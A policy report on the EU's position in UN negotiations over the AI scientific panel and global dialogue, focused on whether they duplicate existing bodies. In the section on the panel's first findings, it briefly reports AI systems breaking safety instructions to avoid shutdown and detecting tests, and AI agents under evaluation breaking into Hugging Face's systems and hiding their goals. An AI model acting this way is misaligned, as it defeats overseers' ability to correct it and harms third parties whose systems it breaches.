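Breaking silence did not remove any of the remaining bodies from the text. When Rev 4 circulated at the end of August, Alexander noted that it still included the panel, the dialogue and the proposal for an office. Kleinwächter replied that Geneva, where the IGF has its secretariat, had kept the status quo while New York had gained something extra, and he thought the imbalance was growing. This institutional outcome was close to the opposite of what the EU had asked for in April.

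### Was duplication a good argument?

New UN bodies could have duplicated existing work on AI. UNESCO's members adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and the OECD and the G20 had both had AI principles since 2019. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. In the zero draft itself, the co-facilitators proposed building AI skills through existing programmes at ITU, UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

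The Internet Society added that each new process needs people to attend it, and small or poorly funded countries and organisations have few to send. A government with two or three diplomats covering technology may be worse off with five places to discuss AI than with two. This concern has little to do with protecting rich countries' forums.

The main reply is that the OECD and the G20 have too few members. The OECD has 38, most of them rich, and the G20 has fewer. Narayanan describes their efforts on AI as geographically fragmented and far from global, with UNESCO's Recommendation as perhaps the only exception. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, took part in none of them. Only seven countries took part in all seven, three of them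 EU members (France, Germany and Italy).

The advisory body made seven recommendations, including the panel, the dialogue and the fund. It had an obvious interest in a larger role for the UN, and its count leaves out UNESCO and ITU, to which almost every country belongs. But UNESCO's work on AI centres on ethics, and ITU's on technical standards and practical uses. Neither offered a regular scientific assessment for all UN members or a general discussion of how to govern AI, which the panel and the dialogue were meant to provide.

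The duplication argument is strongest against the office, reasonable against the fund and weak against the panel and the dialogue. The EU came close to this position itself when it welcomed talks on the panel. Its alternative, adapting existing bodies, could have answered the complaint about membership if it meant using ITU or UNESCO, but not if it meant using the OECD. In February 2024, the EU had wanted the compact to follow the OECD's AI principles.

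## What became of the scientific panel and the global dialogue?

By December 2026 the panel had published a preliminary report and a shorter brief, and the dialogue had met once, in Geneva. The EU supported both bodies from 2025 onwards. It mostly tried to keep the panel independent and the dialogue open to non-governmental groups, though it also continued to warn against duplication.

### The 2025 negotiation

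Costa Rica and Spain co-facilitated the talks on how the two bodies would work, so an EU member was again one of the two drafters. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), delegations first met on 17 January and went through the zero draft five times in April and May. Non-governmental groups could send in comments for three weeks in February, and they had a consultation on 18 February and an information session in April. The 2025 drafts were separate texts from the compact's drafts, though both sets were labelled from zero draft to Rev 4.

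The co-facilitators summarised the first round of views in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. They described a panel of independent experts that would assess AI at least once a year and give early warnings about fast-moving technology. Candidates would come from open nominations, and a committee would oversee the selection. The dialogue would have connected tracks for governments and for other groups, and its outputs would be non-binding.

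Much of the later argument was about how much control governments should have. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, compares the drafts. Rev 1, in May, had an independent appointment committee for the panel and a fully multistakeholder dialogue. In Rev 2, on 4 June, the co-facilitators gave states more control over appointments and limited other groups to a single plenary segment of the dialogue.

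Even so, the G77 and China could not support Rev 2. They wanted member states to have the leading role and arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the group, describes the dispute over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance. Governments of the Global North opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke does not single out the EU, but its later statements strongly suggest that it shared the Global North's position.

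Both sides had a reasonable case. On the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. This gives them a reason to accept the results, but an assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and political disputes have made approval harder. By the time an AI panel on that schedule reported, most of the systems it had assessed would be out of use. On the other hand, governments may ignore a panel they had no part in guiding, and poor countries have few other ways of getting their questions studied. Nearly everyone agreed, however, that the panel should be independent of technology companies.

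The co-facilitators then tightened the membership rules in Rev 3, on 24 June. They barred UN employees, allowed no more than two members per nationality and required disclosure of conflicts of interest, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). They also planned a separate resolution on AI governance before the compact's review in 2027. *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), published by the civil society project CADE, reports that the planned resolution became a negotiated declaration in Rev 4, on 17 July. In the final text, states promised only consultations to agree "common understandings on priority areas".

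The General Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 26 August. The Group of 77 and China (2025) joined the consensus but warned other delegations not to mistake their flexibility for a willingness to compromise on core priorities, the first of which was support for building AI skills and institutions. They had also sought a role in nominations, a clear outcome for the dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework. The EU also joined, although it was not entirely satisfied with the text, and named the panel's independence and the dialogue's multistakeholder character as its priorities.

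### The rules in resolution 79/325

The final rules are in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call with published criteria and recommends 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The Assembly then appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

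Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which interests would disqualify someone or who would decide.

The panel reviews existing research and does not conduct its own. It issues one summary report a year, which must be relevant to policy without recommending any particular policy, and it can add thematic briefs when it sees a need. The reports do not require governments' approval, but the panel's two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, brief the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views.

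The dialogue lasts up to two days a year, alternates between Geneva and New York, and takes place alongside an existing UN meeting. Governments have their own high-level segment, but the plenary is for all stakeholders. The themes include human rights, gaps in capacity, open-source AI and the compatibility of different countries' rules. Two co-chairs write a summary of each dialogue, so governments do not have to negotiate a text. However, the co-chairs of the second dialogue must seek "common understandings" in consultations among governments, taking account of contributions from others. Like the compact, the resolution excludes military AI.

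The G77's main demand led to little new funding. The resolution encourages UN agencies to take the work of both bodies into account when they help countries build AI capacity, but only within their existing resources. Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary donations. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York could also create visa problems for some of them. Chatham House considered both bodies deliberately cautious in design and expected difficulties with funding, US-China rivalry, and enforcement.

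At the launch of the dialogue on 25 September 2025, Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, spoke for the European Union (2025). She called the UN "an appropriate forum" for dealing with the global impact of new technology, and asked for a panel with legal, social and ethical expertise as well as technical expertise. She also wanted all relevant UN agencies to support the two bodies, partly to "prevent duplication of efforts", which the EU had warned about earlier.

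### The vote on the panel's members

The Secretary-General chose his list of panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). The Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote on 12 February 2026, but the United States asked for one. Its representative described the panel and the dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

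The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. No EU member voted against or abstained. Since 72 states did not vote, one or two EU members may have been absent, but Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of all 27. Fifteen other countries aligned themselves with its statement, which called the panel's independence "essential to its legitimacy".

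Ukraine, one of the fifteen, supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, whom it accused of having links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. The complaint shows a weakness in the rules, because the Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list and could not reject them individually.

Ten of the 40 members are nationals of EU countries, including two from Germany. They make up a quarter of the panel, while EU countries are about a seventh of the UN's member states. The United States and China have two members each. Members may not take instructions from governments, so these numbers are weak evidence of the EU's influence over the panel, though they may help to explain why the EU was comfortable with the selection.

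### What the EU asked for before the Geneva meeting

El Salvador and Estonia, an EU member, co-chaired the first dialogue. As they prepared for it, the EU told them on 8 April that it was "of utmost importance to avoid further fragmentation" of AI governance. The EU thought the dialogue would be beneficial for its universal membership and for bringing coherence to existing initiatives. It criticised the draft programme for having more than a day of plenary speeches and two overlapping sessions on the compatibility of countries' rules.

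In the same speech the EU called for a "clear follow-up mechanism" to track whether governments kept the human rights commitments they made in Geneva. This is in tension with its warnings about new processes. It was also ambitious, because the meeting would produce only a summary by two ambassadors, with no agreed commitments to track.

The EU was more specific on 14 May. In *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Daphné Barbotte of the EU delegation to the UN suggested using the dialogue to map existing resources, from UN agencies to the OECD and the Council of Europe, "identify genuine gaps", and examine which mechanisms had produced results and which had duplicated effort. This was a better argument about duplication than the EU had made in 2024, because it allowed for the possibility that some of the older bodies were the problem. Barbotte also invited contributions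 from regional groups outside the EU and OECD, such as the African Union.

The EU objected to a theme that grouped human rights with transparency, accountability and human oversight. Human rights are binding legal obligations, Barbotte said, while the other three are mainly safeguards that help to enforce them. She wanted international human rights law to serve as a common minimum for different national systems, and supported independent audits of AI systems because companies' assessments of their own products could not be enough. She proposed regular open consultations and informal groups to continue the discussions after Geneva, until May 2027.

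On 19 June the panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, answered questions from the Assembly. The European Union asked how the panel handled conflicts of interest when many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations. The concern has some basis, since by Oweke's count, four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

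At the same meeting, India's Parvathaneni (2026) insisted in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the panel's work stay "firmly anchored in the mandate agreed by Member States". The EU had little reason to disagree, but it was more worried about outsiders influencing the panel than about the panel exceeding its mandate.

### The panel's first findings

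The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

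Much of the report is about inequality. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but use is far lower in the Global South. By recent estimates, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models. The report also covers jobs, children's safety, human rights and the uses of AI in medicine and farming.

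The panel found dozens of instruments for ethics and human rights in AI, but described them as fragmented and seldom tested for their effects. This finding gives some support to the EU's request for a map of existing efforts, but it is also a little uncomfortable for the EU, which has written many such instruments.

The report partly answers the questions from June. Panel members have the status of UN experts on mission and have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. This promise covers orders from an employer, but it does less to address the subtler problem of members assessing technology that their employers sell. Members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point.

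The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that basic security practices had been neglected. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control. In June, the EU had suggested nine subjects for briefs, including cybersecurity and recent developments in AI but not loss of control.

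### The dialogue in Geneva

The dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, gave the EU's speech, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). He argued that politicians were making decisions about AI based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that the panel could give them a factual baseline. He therefore called it "critical" that the panel work free of external pressure. He presented the EU's risk-based rules as a way to build trust in AI and spent some time on Europe's investment in computing, but did not raise duplication.

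Human rights still divided the participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, compares their written statements. The statements from the EU, Australia and Uruguay refer to AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement from the G77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 earlier in the year, so this omission does not mean that all the group's members were indifferent. *Dialogue as Governance* describes more common ground on access to AI technology.

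The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. It lists four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI could help development a great deal, if countries build the capacity to use it and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions determine which countries benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
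- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the AI life cycle.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so existing initiatives need more coherence.

The last two points are close to what the EU had asked for, but they are general enough for almost anyone to accept. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what governments had disputed since 2023.

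Attendance was high, although the counts vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The European Union's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

### Did the duplication happen?

The panel is comparable to the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government commissioned from Bengio in 2023. An advisory group nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN supported that work. Both projects review existing research, and both of their reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The two overlap considerably on the risks of advanced AI, and Bengio leads both.

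But the Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI, while the panel also assesses benefits, inequality and effects on particular sectors. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, so governments that had no part in the British project have more reason to use the panel's findings. Two reports on the same dangers are also fairly cheap to produce and may be useful to check against each other. The larger burden is probably the time experts have to spend contributing to both.

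The panel relies partly on existing UN staff. Officials from ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office served as rapporteurs for its first report, much as the EU had hoped. However, the UN digital office that states had argued over in 2024 coordinates its work. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted to give that office the secretariat and had wanted to use a working group of UN agencies instead.

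The event most similar to the General Assembly's dialogue was also held within the UN system. ITU hosted an "AI Governance Dialogue" in Geneva on 10 July 2025, as part of its AI for Good summit. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) records that it brought together ministers, companies, academics and civil society, with around 170 countries represented. The General Assembly's dialogue met a year later in the same city, alongside the same summit and under a very similar name. The two might have seemed much alike to a delegate who attended both, but the later one also had a mandate from all UN members, the panel's report and a link to the compact's review.

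The international AI summits overlap less with the dialogue. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026) credits the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with a shared vocabulary for the risks of advanced AI, and the 2024 Seoul summit with a commitment to a network of AI safety institutes. Paris in 2025 concentrated on investment, and New Delhi in 2026 on the Global South. The summits' theme changes with the host, while the dialogue has a standing list of subjects. The summits have also been better at mobilising money and political attention. The dialogue has not replaced them, and Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

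The IGF also discusses AI, but as one subject among many, and it has no high-level task comparable to the "common understandings". In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, non-governmental participants asked the dialogue's co-chairs and secretariat to attend the IGF and consult a wider range of people there. They evidently saw the IGF as a useful addition to the dialogue.

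On this evidence, the EU's fear came true only in part. There is now one more annual meeting and one more report in addition to the older ones. But the dialogue was held in the same week as AI for Good and the WSIS Forum, so small delegations could attend all three in one trip. There is less evidence that the dialogue has made the older initiatives more coherent, though it has met only once.

### What is scheduled for 2027

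The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation. The panel will present its next annual report there. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) names the dialogue's co-chairs, appointed on 16 October, as the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. For the first time, neither co-chair comes from an EU country.

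Their harder job is to agree on the "common understandings" with governments. Joris de Mooij of New York University points out in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. The consultations will also be a test for the EU, because they are intergovernmental and other groups can only contribute views.

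The results will go to the high-level review of the compact, during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The resolution does not specify a date within that session. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) puts the review in September 2027, while Oweke expects it between October 2027 and August 2028.

At the review, states may decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue. Oweke thinks states could renew both, add a negotiated outcome to the dialogue, start talks on a legal instrument or close both down. The current panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could decide while they are still in office.
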